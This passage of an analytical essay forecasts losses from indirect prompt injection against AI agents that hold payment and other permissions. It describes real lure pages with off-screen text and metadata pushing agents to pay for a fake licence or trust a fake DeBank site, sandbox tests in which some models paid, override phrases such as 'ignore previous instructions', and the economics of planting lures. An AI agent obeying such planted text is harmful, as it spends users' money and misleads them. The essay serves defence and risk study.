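# Forecasting harm from AI agents before they are given the permissions that make it possible

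## How a planted instruction becomes a loss, and where permission comes in

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by using tools such as a web browser, a shell (a computer's command line) or a payment account. As it works, it reads text that strangers wrote, such as web pages, emails, product reviews and software documentation. Its language model sometimes treats instructions in that text as though they came from the user. Security researchers use the term indirect prompt injection for an attack that plants such instructions to make the agent act against its user's wishes. The attacker needs no access to the user's conversation with the agent and only has to put the text somewhere the agent will look. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) credits Greshake and colleagues, along with Liu and colleagues, with introducing the idea. Parker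 (2025), writing for Google's Chrome security team, called indirect prompt injection the primary new threat to browsers that act on a user's behalf, with unwanted payments among the possible results.

Attackers have started planting such instructions. It is harder to say when these instructions will cost people money on any significant scale, partly because many agents cannot yet pay for anything, or can do so only with a person's approval. A case from the summer of 2026 includes most of the relevant parts.

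### The three-dollar licence

In early July 2026 the security company Zscaler described two campaigns that its researchers had found on the open web. The main one, detailed in Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, used a page posing as the documentation for a fake Python library named requests-secure-v2. The attacker had filled the page with phrases that a developer, or a developer's agent, might search for when an installation fails, a trick known as SEO poisoning. Zscaler's *CXO Monthly Roundup* (2026) shows the page among the top results in a search for the library's documentation, but the search included the fake library's name, which few people would have had reason to type. A repository of the same name on the code-sharing site GitHub also pointed to the page, and may have been the more likely route to it.

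The page carried its instructions twice. One copy was in structured metadata of the kind that helps search engines interpret a site. According to this copy, a developer had to buy a $3 licence key to clear an error, and a link led to a checkout run by Stripe, a card-payment company. The other copy was in text that the page's styling pushed far off the left edge of the screen, where a human visitor would never see it but software reading the page's code would. The page also contained code to send about 0.0012 ETH, the currency of the Ethereum network, to a fixed wallet address. After that payment went through, the code generated and displayed a fake key to make the purchase look successful.

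Amit Banker, Zscaler's director of security research, suspects that the attacker chose the price carefully. He suggested in SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning* that sums of one to five dollars are small enough to avoid fraud alerts and fit within agents' typical spending limits.

To test the page, Zscaler built an agent with a browser and a payment tool. It told the agent to help developers with coding problems and to decide for itself which tools to use. Zscaler ran the agent on 26 language models in a sandbox with no real funds, and deliberately set no spending limit. The agent paid when running on four of the models: Meta's Llama 3.3 70B Instruct and Llama 3.2 90B Vision Instruct, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Zscaler described the outcome as "measurable real-world impact", which is too strong for a sandbox test. The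 company sells products that detect pages like this one, and its post includes the name those products use to flag them.

There is little reason to doubt that the pages themselves were real. Zscaler traced the attacker to ten GitHub repositories, each linked to a similar site. Unit 42, the research arm of the rival security company Palo Alto Networks, had already described one of those sites in *Fooling AI Agents* in March 2026. It was a fake runners' blog with off-screen text pressing agents to buy a pair of $45 shoes by card or cryptocurrency. So someone had been trying for at least four months to get agents to spend money.

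Nobody has shown that a real agent paid, although *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident database, records financial losses. Ethereum transactions are public, so Zscaler could look up the attacker's wallet. The wallet had received payments, but they were larger than the page asked for, and Zscaler guesses that the attacker had used the same address in earlier frauds. Outsiders cannot inspect the Stripe account. The page also made the same offer openly to human visitors, so even a payment of exactly the right size would not show whether the attacker had fooled a developer or a developer's agent.

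The second campaign didn't ask for money but imitated DeBank, a popular service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, at a look-alike address. Hidden text on the page told language models to ignore their earlier instructions and rank the fake site first for searches such as "Is DeBank safe?". Zscaler removed the payment tool and asked the same 26 models which addresses they would trust. None chose the fake when Zscaler also supplied the real site. Without the real site, GPT-5.4 accepted the fake alongside other web sources, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when it was the only page supplied. An agent that passes on such a judgement spends no money itself, but the danger is that its user will believe it and log in to the fake site.

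### From lure to loss

Both of Zscaler's pages are lures. A lure is a page, message or file that an attacker has planted and that contains an indirect prompt injection. Several more things have to go wrong before anyone loses money.

A lure works only if an agent reads it, and the encounter rate is the probability that this happens during one task. The rate depends on what people ask their agents to look up and on how search engines rank the results. Zscaler's evidence about it is thin, because ten sites and a high ranking for an obscure search term don't show how many agents visited the sites.

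The agent then has to obey the lure it has read. The probability that it does is the compliance rate, which laboratories call the attack success rate. Four models out of 26, or 15%, is a share of models and not a compliance rate. A rate for agents in actual use would weight each model by the number of tasks it handles, and a model that nobody connects to a payment account would have zero weight.

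An agent that obeys a planted instruction gains the attacker little unless it also holds the right permission, meaning authority to take a kind of action, such as paying or running commands, with or without human approval each time. Users and firms grant permission within the bounds set by the agent's maker and the law. In Zscaler's test the researchers granted it in full, which was sensible for a test of compliance but doesn't show how many people have done the same. Exposure measures this as the number of tasks that agents holding the relevant permission carry out in a period. The relevant permission depends on the lure. A million tasks by agents that can only read and summarise would add nothing to exposure for the fake licence page, but could add a good deal for the fake DeBank site, which needed only an agent whose advice somebody would follow.

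The action must next get past any safeguards, which are checks outside the model, such as a spending limit or a confirmation request, that can stop it. They help because text that manipulates the model does not also raise the spending limit. Attackers can still design around them. A cap of $50 per purchase would not stop the purchase of a $3 licence, and if Banker is right, the price was set with such caps in mind. Banker advised requiring human approval for every financial transaction, which would cover purchases at any price, provided the human reads each request before approving it.

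An incident is a case in which a real agent obeys a lure and someone loses money, data or control as a result. The four sandbox payments do not qualify. The detection rate is the share of incidents that someone notices, attributes to an agent and records. A $3 charge might never be recorded, because the cardholder may overlook it, a developer who notices it may mistake it for a real licence fee, or one who works out what happened may not think $3 worth reporting.

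An incident requires every step to succeed, so the expected number of incidents is the product of these quantities. If one is close to zero, the total can stay close to zero even when the others are large.

### What an agent could do and what it may do

Permission has plausibly been one of those small factors for much of the history of AI agents. People can easily confuse it with capability, which is what an agent could do given its tools and skill.

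Claude in Chrome, a browser extension from the AI company Anthropic, is able to shop online but isn't permitted to. It can navigate websites, click and fill in forms, which is most of what an online purchase involves. Users can have the agent ask before each action, have an automatic check screen each action, or skip approvals altogether. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* lists purchases and financial transactions as prohibited in all three modes. An agent under that rule could read the fake documentation page, believe all of it, and still have no authority to buy the key.

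How much protection the rule gives depends on where Anthropic enforces it. Software outside the model that blocks purchases would fully count as a safeguard. A rule the model learned in training is weaker, because a lure that leads the model to try to buy the licence may also lead it to treat the rule as not applying. Anthropic does not specify in the guide which it relies on for purchases, though its *Use Claude in Chrome safely* describes separate classifiers that screen incoming text and proposed actions.

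*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* gives an example of permission without capability. It imagines an agent that runs continuously in the background without supervision and whose only tool is a calculator. The agent already has nearly as much latitude as it could be given. Even if its owner also gave it a company card, a planted instruction could not make it spend money, because it has no way to reach a checkout. The essay argues more broadly that developers can decide how much autonomy an agent has separately from how capable they make it. For example, a very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every step.

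Permissions can also change while the basic ability stays the same. When Anthropic launched the Chrome extension, it blocked access to financial-services sites, as BGR's *Anthropic Just Launched A Claude Agent For The Chrome Browser* reported. Anthropic now lets the extension open such sites if the user agrees. Loading a bank's web page was never technically difficult. Anthropic also reports much better resistance to injected instructions than it did at launch, which may be why it relaxed the rule. Model quality therefore affects permissions only when somebody decides to act on it.

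### Why capability gives the wrong date

A forecaster who looks only at capability in effect assumes that agents are given permission as soon as they are able to use it. At first, this assumption makes the forecaster predict harm too early.

Simon Willison, a software developer who writes often about prompt injection, predicted a major security breach within six months in an episode of *Screaming in the Cloud* that he posted in August 2025. According to *Simon Willison on Agentic Engineering and the Future of Code*, a summary of a later interview, he had made this prediction every six months for three years and it had not yet come true. Willison was right about the weakness, since researchers had repeatedly demonstrated severe attacks. But Unit 42 noted in March 2026 that the cases seen in practice had mostly been petty, such as job applicants hiding "hire me" messages in their résumés. Agents'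 lack of permission would explain the gap, but thieves may also have had easier ways to steal, and some breaches may have gone unrecorded.

More direct evidence of a lag comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses the term "deployment overhang" for the gap between the autonomy that models can handle and the autonomy they exercise. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest stretches of unattended work nearly doubled. The increase was smooth across model releases, whereas it should have jumped with each new model if capability alone were driving it. New users let the agent run with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions behind them did so in more than 40%. Anthropic has a commercial interest in concluding that its models deserve more trust than they get, and these figures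 concern writing code, where a mistake is usually easier to undo than a payment. They still suggest that users grant more permission as they get used to an agent, at a pace that no test of the model's skill would reveal.

Later, the same forecaster is likely to make the opposite error and predict too few incidents. If agents with authority to make payments do a hundred times as many tasks, while the models, lures and safeguards stay the same, incidents should also rise about a hundredfold without any change in capability scores.

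Permission can spread quickly. The first line of code for OpenClaw, a personal assistant agent, was written on 25 November 2025. Willison (2026) reports in *Highlights from my conversation about agentic engineering on Lenny’s Podcast* that hundreds of thousands of people had set it up by early April, despite its security problems and a fiddly installation that required them to create access keys and tokens. Willison also dates a marked improvement in coding models to November 2025, so the case does not cleanly separate the effect of better models from that of wider permissions. Better models may have made such an assistant worth having, but users were exposed because they gave it their keys.

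Forecasters need leading indicators that they can measure now and that change before the incident rate does. Capability scores can serve this purpose, but the settings of popular agents are more directly connected to losses. Anthropic has made automatic approval the default in one version of its Chrome side panel, while keeping purchases on the prohibited list. Once a company takes purchases off such a list, exposure to pages like the fake licence offer can start to rise before anyone loses money.

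## A model of the incident rate when permission is the limit

For any one kind of permission, the steps from lure to loss multiply together to give an expected number of incidents over some period:

expected incidents = exposure × encounter rate × compliance rate × (1 − share stopped by safeguards)

The public record will contain only some of them:

recorded incidents = expected incidents × detection rate

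Suppose, using invented figures, that agents that can make payments carry out 10 million tasks in a month, and one task in 100,000 exposes the agent to a lure meant to make it send money. Agents would then read 100 lures that month. If they comply with 5% of them, and safeguards stop 80% of the payments they attempt, one payment goes through. If 10% of such incidents are detected, an incident database would gain about one entry every ten months. Raising the share of payments that safeguards stop from 80% to 90% would halve the number of incidents, as would halving the compliance rate.

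Payments, shell commands and access to private data each need a separate calculation, because different users grant these permissions and attackers use different lures to exploit them. To estimate the financial loss, a forecaster would also have to multiply the number of incidents by the average loss per incident.

Risk analysts already multiply factors in this way. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues at the research organisation SaferAI, 2025) multiplies how often a chain of events begins, the probability that it runs to the end, and the resulting harm. For cyber attacks, it calculates the frequency from the number of attackers and the attempts each makes in a year. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) multiplies attack volume, success probability and harm per success, then subtracts the same product for a world without AI.

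Counting attackers' attempts makes sense for break-ins, where someone goes after a particular target, but is less useful for lures, because a planted page is one attempt whether no agents read it or a million do. Counting from the agent's tasks avoids this problem and includes permission in the calculation through exposure. But the subtraction in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* still matters for estimating total harm, because some people whose agents buy a fake $3 licence might otherwise have bought it themselves.

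Each factor calls for a different kind of evidence.

| Factor | Evidence that can help estimate it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | Adoption figures, product settings, usage logs | The number of installations does not show what users have permitted |
| Encounter rate | Counts of planted instructions | A count of pages does not show how often agents read them |
| Compliance rate | Laboratory tests | Researchers' lures and models may differ from those in use |
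| Share stopped by safeguards | Product documentation, tests with safeguards switched on | Attackers can design around known limits |
| Detection rate | Loss records, checked against other estimates of losses | Unnoticed incidents leave little to count |

The history of earlier technologies is mainly useful for estimating how these factors change over time, and experts have to estimate whatever nobody has measured.

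The equation for expected incidents is exact if each factor describes only the cases that passed the previous step. Forecasters rarely have such figures. The encounter rate might come from a crawl of the web and the compliance rate from a laboratory, and multiplying the two assumes that agents which encounter lures are about as likely to obey them as the agents that researchers test. Suppose half of all tasks go to agents that read a lure in three tasks out of 100,000 and obey 10% of the time, while the rest go to agents that read one in 100,000 and never obey. Multiplying the average encounter rate (two in 100,000) by the average compliance rate (5%) gives one obeyed lure per million tasks, but the true figure is 1.5 per million.

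### Gradual growth and sudden jumps

Exposure depends on how many people and firms have granted a permission and on how many tasks they give their agents. For the number who have granted it, a reasonable starting point is the model of new-product adoption that Frank Bass published in 1969:

dN/dt = (p + qN/m)(m − N)

Here N is the number of people who have adopted the product by time t, and m is the number who eventually will. The coefficient p represents adoption on people's own initiative, and q represents adoption by copying others, so the effect of q grows with the share who have already adopted. For AI agents, "adopting" would mean granting an agent a permission, such as authority to make payments.

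Adoption follows an S-shaped curve. If p is 0.03 a year and q is 0.4, about 4% of the eventual adopters have adopted after one year, 16% after three years and 46% after six. Growth is fastest at around six years. A forecaster who saw only the first year could easily conclude that adoption was barely growing.

Early data are also a poor guide to where the curve will level off. Multiplying out the right-hand side gives pm + (q − p)N − (q/m)N². While N is small compared with m, the last term is close to zero, so early figures can be used to estimate pm and q − p but provide very little information about m itself. An eventual total of one million users might fit the first year or two of data almost as well as a hundred million. The basic model also doesn't allow N to fall, although users can withdraw a permission and companies can withdraw it for them.

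Bass's equation describes many people deciding separately, but permission also depends on decisions that one company or regulator makes for everyone at once. If a vendor switches payments on by default, N jumps that day. If a vendor or regulator only lifts a ban, m rises and N starts growing faster from its old level. With the same values of p and q, and half a million adopters out of an eventual one million, adoption runs at 115,000 a year. Raising m to ten million immediately lifts the rate to 475,000 a year, but N is still half a million on the first day.

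Anthropic's ban on purchases by its Chrome extension shows why past exposure can be a poor guide to future exposure. Under the ban, installations could grow for years while exposure to payment lures through the extension stayed near zero. A trend line fitted to those years would predict near-zero exposure even if Anthropic were about to change the rule.

The United Kingdom has a regulatory decision of this sort pending. PYMNTS's *UK's FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026) reported in October that the Financial Conduct Authority plans a framework for agents in finance, covering their identity, delegated authority, accountability and execution. In November the regulator updated its guidance for agent products that may be offering regulated financial services, according to PYMNTS's *FCA Warns Companies Against Unregulated Agentic Activity* (2026). Clear rules on delegated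 authority might encourage banks to accept payments that agents initiate, or they might require a person to approve each one. A forecaster can't determine from past usage figures which is more likely.

Such cases call for a forecast by scenario. Suppose agents with authority to pay now carry out 100,000 tasks a month, growing by 5% a month to about 180,000 in a year. Suppose also that another vendor's agent handles ten million shopping tasks a month without authority to pay, and that there is a 30% chance that within the year the vendor will allow payments and users will permit them for a tenth of those tasks. Monthly exposure at the end of the year will then be either about 180,000 or about 1.18 million tasks. The weighted average, 480,000, matches neither outcome. Publishing both outcomes with their probabilities is more useful, and the 30% can be revised as consultations close or vendors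 announce new products.

### When planting a lure pays

The attacker's side of the calculation can be almost as simple. Over the lifetime of a lure,

expected receipts = readings by agents able to pay × compliance rate × (1 − share stopped by safeguards) × amount kept per payment

A lure is worth placing when it is expected to bring in more money than it costs. Suppose the page selling the $3 licence cost $30 to set up, including the attacker's time, and the attacker keeps the full $3. The page then needs more than ten successful payments to make a profit. If agents obey 5% of the time and safeguards stop 80% of the resulting payment attempts, each reading earns an average of three cents, so the page needs more than 1,000 readings by agents that can pay.

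Those readings don't have to come soon. The attacker might plant the page before any agent can pay, seeing a 10% chance that agents that can pay will become common while the page is still up and read it 20,000 times. Expected receipts are then 10% of $600, or $60. That is more than the $30 cost of planting the page, so planting it is a good bet even though it will probably earn nothing.

Real costs may be lower than that. Zscaler linked the licence scam to sister sites with different cover stories, including restaurant reservations, visa applications and royalty-free images. Once the attacker had built one site, the others probably took little extra work. The licence page could also take money from human visitors, so it might have covered its costs without fooling any agents.

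*Fake News, Real Crashes* (2026), a study of attacks on trading agents, gives a more extreme estimate of the cost. The attacker posts one invented news item, such as a report of a chief executive's arrest, where the agents will read it. The study estimates that generating the text costs less than a cent and treats the cost of posting it as negligible. In a simulation on historical data, one item caused each agent to place about $16,000 of trades. By trading ahead of the agents, the attacker would make only an estimated $10 per agent, but the total grows with the number of agents following the same feed, while the cost of the item stays the same. If opening accounts and avoiding detection cost $1,000 in total, the attack would lose money with 50 agents on the feed and make money with 200.

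A planted lure is weak evidence that losses are imminent. How much it should change a forecast depends on how much more likely attackers are to plant one when losses are close than when they are distant. Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance to significant losses within a year and then learns that someone has planted a lure. If attackers had a 90% chance of planting one when losses were that close, and an 80% chance otherwise, the forecast should rise only to 22%. The easier it is to plant lures, the closer those two probabilities are likely to be.

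Attackers provide better evidence when they spend money or effort they would regret if no money came in. They might, for example, buy advertisements to bring agents to a page, or repeatedly rewrite a lure to get past one product's latest defences. Renewing a cheap domain name would be weaker evidence.

### Why many feasible attacks stay rare

An attack that works in a demonstration can still be unprofitable. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) uses this idea to explain why most internet users escape harm each year even though many ignore security advice. It cites a survey in which 90% of people reused passwords across accounts, along with estimates that fewer than 5% of users had an account hijacked in a year.

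There are far too few attackers to find and exploit every victim's weakest point, although this is a common assumption in security. Florêncio and Herley instead modelled criminals who attack large numbers of strangers for money, without knowing in advance who is vulnerable or worth robbing. Such an attacker earns the average across everyone attacked, so a few excellent targets help little unless the attacker can identify them cheaply.

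Their example is a person who uses their dog's name as the password to a bank account holding $100. They suppose that 1% of users do this, that software can discover the dog's name for 1% of users, and that it can discover the bank username for 1%. The attack then works on only one user in a million. If 100 criminals try it, they all get into the same accounts and have to share the money. Each criminal makes an average of a millionth of a dollar per person attacked, which is less than it costs to research that person's dog.

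Attacks also stay rare when criminals have easier or more profitable options. Florêncio and Herley mention a technique for using stolen European bank cards without knowing the PIN. Thieves had little need for it, since European shops also accepted American cards, which lacked PIN protection. Agent hijacking may likewise stay rare as long as ordinary fraud against people pays better.

But the argument is less reassuring for lures than for guessed passwords. Florêncio and Herley's explanation depends heavily on the cost of failed attempts. Someone who plants a web page does not have to research each visitor, and loses almost nothing when an agent without a payment account reads it.

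Herley anticipated part of this objection in *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale*. Attacks cost something to set up, he argues; if they were free, criminals would attack every target continuously, and there would be far more spam than there is. Turning access into money is also harder than it looks, because banks can reverse most transfers once they discover a fraud. Thieves therefore need "money mules", who receive a stolen transfer and send it on by a route that is hard to reverse. Mules are scarce because each is usable only once or twice, which helps explain why stolen bank credentials sell for such a small fraction of the balances they unlock.

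An agent allowed to make payments could remove much of that difficulty by sending the money itself. The fake licence page accepted cryptocurrency, which nobody can recall the way a bank can recall a transfer. It also accepted cards, where the payment company can close the attacker's account and refund the victims. The payment method an agent uses may therefore matter to criminals as much as whether it can pay at all.

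Agents may also lack the protection of variety. Florêncio and Herley argue that users can all be careless and still avoid harm if they are careless in different ways, because no single attack then catches enough of them. Many customers' agents run on the same few language models, so a lure that works on a popular model could catch a large share of them at once.

In *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025) also challenge the older economics. They argue that language models will make it worthwhile to attack software with few users and to tailor extortion to each victim, because a model can do work that used to take a person. In one experiment they searched half a million emails from the collapsed energy company Enron. A conventional scanning tool found slightly more than 300 passwords, and just under 70% of its hits were correct. A language model found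 more than 600, with over 95% correct. The model cost roughly $60 to $100, against $1.50 for the conventional tool, so the extra passwords were not necessarily worth the money, though they expected falling prices to change that. The experiment starts from data the attacker has already stolen and does not involve hijacked agents, but cheaper writing and testing would also help people who plant lures.

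### When one factor moves the others

Exposure is unlikely to rise on its own, because more agents with money to spend would make lures more profitable, and attackers would probably plant more of them.

The break-even condition gives a rough idea of how much this could matter. Suppose attackers keep adding lures until the average one only just covers its cost, and lures compete for the same readers, so that eight times as many lures only double the encounter rate. A hundredfold rise in exposure would then bring a thousand times as many lures and a tenfold rise in the encounter rate, so incidents would increase by a factor of 1,000 instead of 100. The exact figure depends on an untested assumption about competition, and the reasoning applies only once lures are earning money. Still, the result suggests that an estimate with a fixed encounter rate could be far too low.

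Attacks that take work for each target could increase even more sharply. Herley argued in *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* that such attacks reach only a tiny fraction of users, and *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale* explains how that fraction depends on the density of good targets. If one target in 10,000 is worth attacking and the attacker needs one success in 20 attempts, the attacker must find a visible trait that is about 500 times as common among good targets as among the rest. Suppose the good targets are companies whose agents can pay invoices, and their share rises from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000. A trait only about 50 times as common would then be enough. There would be more good targets, and an attacker could find a larger share of them.

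Compliance rates may change too. When agents hold more money, attackers have more reason to test lures on widely available models before publishing them, and model makers have more reason to train against lures, so it isn't obvious whether the compliance rate would rise or fall.

Losses should eventually reduce exposure. A vendor whose customers complain about strange purchases can restore a confirmation step or a ban overnight, and customers can turn off automatic approval themselves. But they respond only to recorded incidents, and not to all of those. If nobody notices a run of $3 charges, permissions will keep widening, whereas a single theft of $50,000 might lead several vendors to tighten their rules within a week. Attackers who keep their thefts small could therefore do more damage in total than those who try for large sums.

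The two feedbacks also work at different speeds. A vendor can extend permission to millions of users in a day, while attackers may need weeks to respond and complaints may take months to add up. A low incident rate in the first months after a jump in exposure is therefore poor evidence that the rate will stay low. A rate measured just before a vendor tightens its rules would overstate the later rate.

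Published risk models only partly account for this. Murray and colleagues make the probability of each step conditional on success at the earlier steps. They acknowledge that they leave out how an attack's chance of success affects the number of people who attempt it, though they expect better odds to attract more attackers. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), the companion paper that applies the method to cyber attacks, also lists the number of attackers and the probability of success as separate risk factors.

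A forecast can underestimate incidents if it ignores the tendency of exposure and the encounter rate to rise together. Suppose each is equally likely to stay at today's level or rise tenfold. If they are independent, incidents have a 25% chance of rising a hundredfold, and the average increase is about thirtyfold. If they always rise together, the chance is 50% and the average increase is about fiftyfold.

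Murray and colleagues preserve some of these links by taking all the values in each simulation run from the same expert, so if an expert expects both many attackers and easy success, both estimates enter the same run. A forecaster of agent incidents could use scenarios to preserve links in a similar way. In a scenario where a large vendor allows payments, the encounter rate should be higher than it is today, and so should the chance that the vendor reverses its decision before the end of the year.

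## Counts of instructions that attackers have already planted

One way to estimate the encounter rate is to count the prompt injections that people have already planted. Researchers have published such counts for the open web and for GitHub, and security companies have described cases from the web and email. Most of the injections they found were not attempts to steal anything, and the evidence that attacks are becoming more common is weaker than the headline figures suggest.

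### The open web

Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. This sample contained 1.2 billion URLs on 24.8 million hosts. They compiled 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injections, such as "ignore previous instructions", and collected every match. Two reviewers then sorted the matches, often in groups of near-identical cases, and kept those that worked as instructions to a machine, leaving 15,387 injections.

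Dividing that total by 1.2 billion pages would overstate the rate, because 3,312 of the injections came from outside Common Crawl. The team found those by searching Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected machines, for pages that contained the phrases, and there is no meaningful page count to divide them by. Common Crawl alone supplied 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight affected pages per million. Those 9,676 pages belonged to only 285 hosts.

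The reviewers also judged what each injection was for, sometimes giving it more than one purpose.

| Apparent purpose | Injections | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupting AI systems, mostly by making them produce nonsense | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Forbidding the reuse of personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Exposing bots | 3,096 | 245 |
| Overriding earlier instructions for no clear purpose | 2,632 | 121 |
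| Promoting a product, source or person | 1,521 | 139 |
| Stealing data | 13 | 10 |

The most common text, with 3,504 copies, was an instruction to the AI system to return random numbers. Site operators wrote 81% of the Common Crawl injections. Much of this seems to be a dispute between websites and the companies that scrape them, and to have little to do with theft from an agent's user.

Nine of the 13 attempts at data theft were aimed at a model's system prompt (the standing instructions from whoever runs it), and only four at secrets. All 13 were on ten pages, so even if all ten came from Common Crawl, they would make up one in 120 million of its pages. An agent that read ten random pages per task would come across one of them about once in 12 million tasks. The worked example in the previous section assumed one lure per 100,000 tasks, a rate 120 times as high.

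Agents don't read pages at random. Attackers can try to push a malicious page up the search rankings, as the maker of the fake licence page did. But Khodayari and colleagues found lower rates of injection on the 10,000 most popular domains, where agents presumably do much of their reading. Their search missed pages behind logins, most injections written in other languages, and any site that shows its injection only to AI agents.

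None of their categories covers payments. The injections with no clear purpose may include a few payment lures, but the phrase list could easily have missed others. The metadata on the fake licence page contained a false statement that a developer had to buy a key, and such a statement need not include a phrase like "ignore previous instructions". Searches for stock phrases are therefore likely to miss some of the more plausible lures.

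Google ran a similar search on several editions of Common Crawl, each with two to three billion pages, to measure the trend over time. Its researchers matched common phrases, used Gemini to classify the intent of each match, and checked the results by hand. In April 2026 they reported that malicious injections had risen by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. If that pace continued, the number would triple in a year.

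Google did not publish the counts behind the percentage. A rise from 25 cases to 33 could easily be chance, while a rise from 2,500 to 3,300 could not if the cases were independent. The cases may not have been independent, though. Khodayari and colleagues found one template, a request for a story, on 1,463 pages from only two hosts. If Google counted pages, a single website owner could have produced much of the increase.

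The malicious category covered attempts to steal data or delete files. Google's researchers thought most of these came from individuals running experiments or pranks, and saw few signs of the more advanced techniques that security researchers published in 2025. They still expected attacks to become more numerous and sophisticated, partly because agents were becoming more valuable targets. That argument is reasonable, but the 32% figure adds little support for it.

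### GitHub

The numbers from GitHub are firmer. GitHub users file "issues", which are mostly bug reports and requests, and "pull requests", which propose changes to code. Many projects now use AI agents to sort the issues or review the changes. These agents read text that anyone with an account can write, and some hold access tokens or can run commands.

For *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly and Babo (2026) collected every public GitHub issue and pull request created from June to September 2026, about 95 million. An archive going back to August 2025 added roughly 48 million items, including comments, for a total of 142.7 million. They searched for text that GitHub leaves out of the displayed page but an agent receives in full, rather than for particular phrases. Two language models screened the results, a further check removed text copied from projects' own templates, and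 reviewers read the remaining 5,251 items individually.

They identified 2,281 items with hidden text addressed to AI agents, or 16 per million. Only 43 of these, or one per 3.3 million items, were attacks, which they defined as attempts to make someone else's agent act against the interests of the person or project it works for. Two thirds of the 2,281 were notes that projects had left for their own agents. In one project, an agent posts a hidden claim on a task so that other agents will leave the task alone.

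The monthly figures show how easily someone could report the growth in a misleading way.

| Month in 2026 | New issues and pull requests (millions) | All hidden text for AI agents, per million | Projects' notes to their own agents | Attacks | Attacks without one account's June batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June | 18.9 | 7.0 | 35 | 15 | 4 |
| July | 22.0 | 9.2 | 84 | 5 | 5 |
| August | 24.8 | 14.7 | 86 | 8 | 8 |
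| September | 29.4 | 15.4 | 297 | 4 | 4 |

Hidden instructions to AI agents on GitHub more than doubled in four months, mostly because projects wrote more notes to their own agents, not because attacks doubled. These notes accounted for 262 of the 319 additional items found in September compared with June. Without them, the rate was 5.2 per million in June and 5.3 in September. It rose to 11.2 in August, when projects posted a lot of text restricting what contributors' agents could do.

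The fall in attacks from 15 to four is misleading too. On 9 June, one account posted the same issue in 11 of its own repositories. The issue contained hidden instructions for any agent working on it to follow the account and "star" its repositories, which makes them look popular. Without that batch, the monthly counts are four, five, eight and four. If the underlying rate were constant at about five a month, monthly counts would usually fall between two and nine, so these figures are compatible with no change. They are also too small to rule out a moderate rise or fall.

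The average of one attack per 3.3 million items is a poor guide to what any particular agent will read, because attackers concentrated on a few well-known projects. Of the 43 attacks, 19 were in repositories belonging to Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub or Elastic. Google's gemini-cli project, a command-line agent, received four between March and August 2026. GitHub numbers a project's issues and pull requests in one sequence, and gemini-cli's numbers advanced by about 7,300 from the first attack to the fourth. In that range, roughly one item in 1,800 was an attack, more than a thousand times the average rate. An agent that reads every new gemini-cli issue is almost certain to encounter attacks, while an agent on a typical project may never see one. The gemini-cli project's agent is also likely to have unusual safeguards, so multiplying average rates could give a badly wrong answer.

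Nakibly and Babo also examined the README files, or introductory pages, of the two million most popular repositories. They found text aimed at agents in 107 and attacks in four, with only two distinct attack texts. A further 250,000 READMEs from newly created repositories contained no attacks. It makes sense that attacks are rare in READMEs, because a project's own maintainers write them and would have to attack the people using their software.

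### False alarms

Keyword searches for prompt injections also match ordinary English and text that quotes attacks to discuss them. Nakibly and Babo searched one month of GitHub data for 3,721 phrases. After they removed the output of AI review tools and text by repository owners, 123 matches remained, of which 116 were false alarms. In 53 of these, the phrase was ordinary English, such as "new instructions". Another 29 were security reports or discussions that quoted an attack, and 12 were tests of software meant to detect one. Counting all 123 matches as injections would have overstated the true number, seven, about seventeenfold.

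Keyword matching worked better on the open web than on GitHub, where unusually many programmers discuss security. Khodayari and colleagues confirmed 43% of their Common Crawl matches. A correction factor from one site may therefore not apply to another, so each count needs its own manual check.

Language models cannot yet do that checking reliably on their own. In the GitHub study, of the items that reached human reviewers, the stronger of the two screening models had labelled 1,019 as attacks. The reviewers agreed in 32 cases and found 11 other attacks that the model had put in a different category. Templates were another large source of error, accounting for 60% of the items that the screening models had kept. GitHub copies a project's template into each new issue or pull request, so a single hidden line can look like the work of hundreds of people.

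Searching for hidden text instead of phrases creates different false alarms. *ASCII smuggling crosses over from AI prompt injection to phishing evasion* (Kochavi and Wolstencroft, 2026) describes fraudsters who put invisible characters in their emails. This technique became popular as a way to hide instructions meant for AI models, but the fraudsters use it for the older purpose of disguising words from email filters. A count of messages with invisible characters would include these emails even if none of them targeted an agent.

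Even an instruction that is really meant for an AI system may be a joke. Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* presents ten cases that the security company Forcepoint found on live websites in April 2026. One asks for a poem about corn. Another tells the AI system to send an API key, a password that software uses, and not to "spit out the flag". In hacking contests, the "flag" is the secret that players have to find, so the page may well be a puzzle. A third is labelled "AI funnies", which Sewani reads as a disguise, but the label could be accurate.

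Companies that sell protection against prompt injection have a commercial reason to describe such pages as attacks. Nakibly and Babo work for one, Radware, but they released every finding with a note explaining its label, so others can check their decisions. They counted six items as attacks that sent data to services popular with security researchers, because a thief could use the same services. People looking for flaws to report therefore probably planted some of the 43 attacks.

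### Old lures and new ones

The number of injections online at one moment is a stock, and the number posted in a month is a flow. The stock can grow even when the flow is steady, because people rarely remove old ones.

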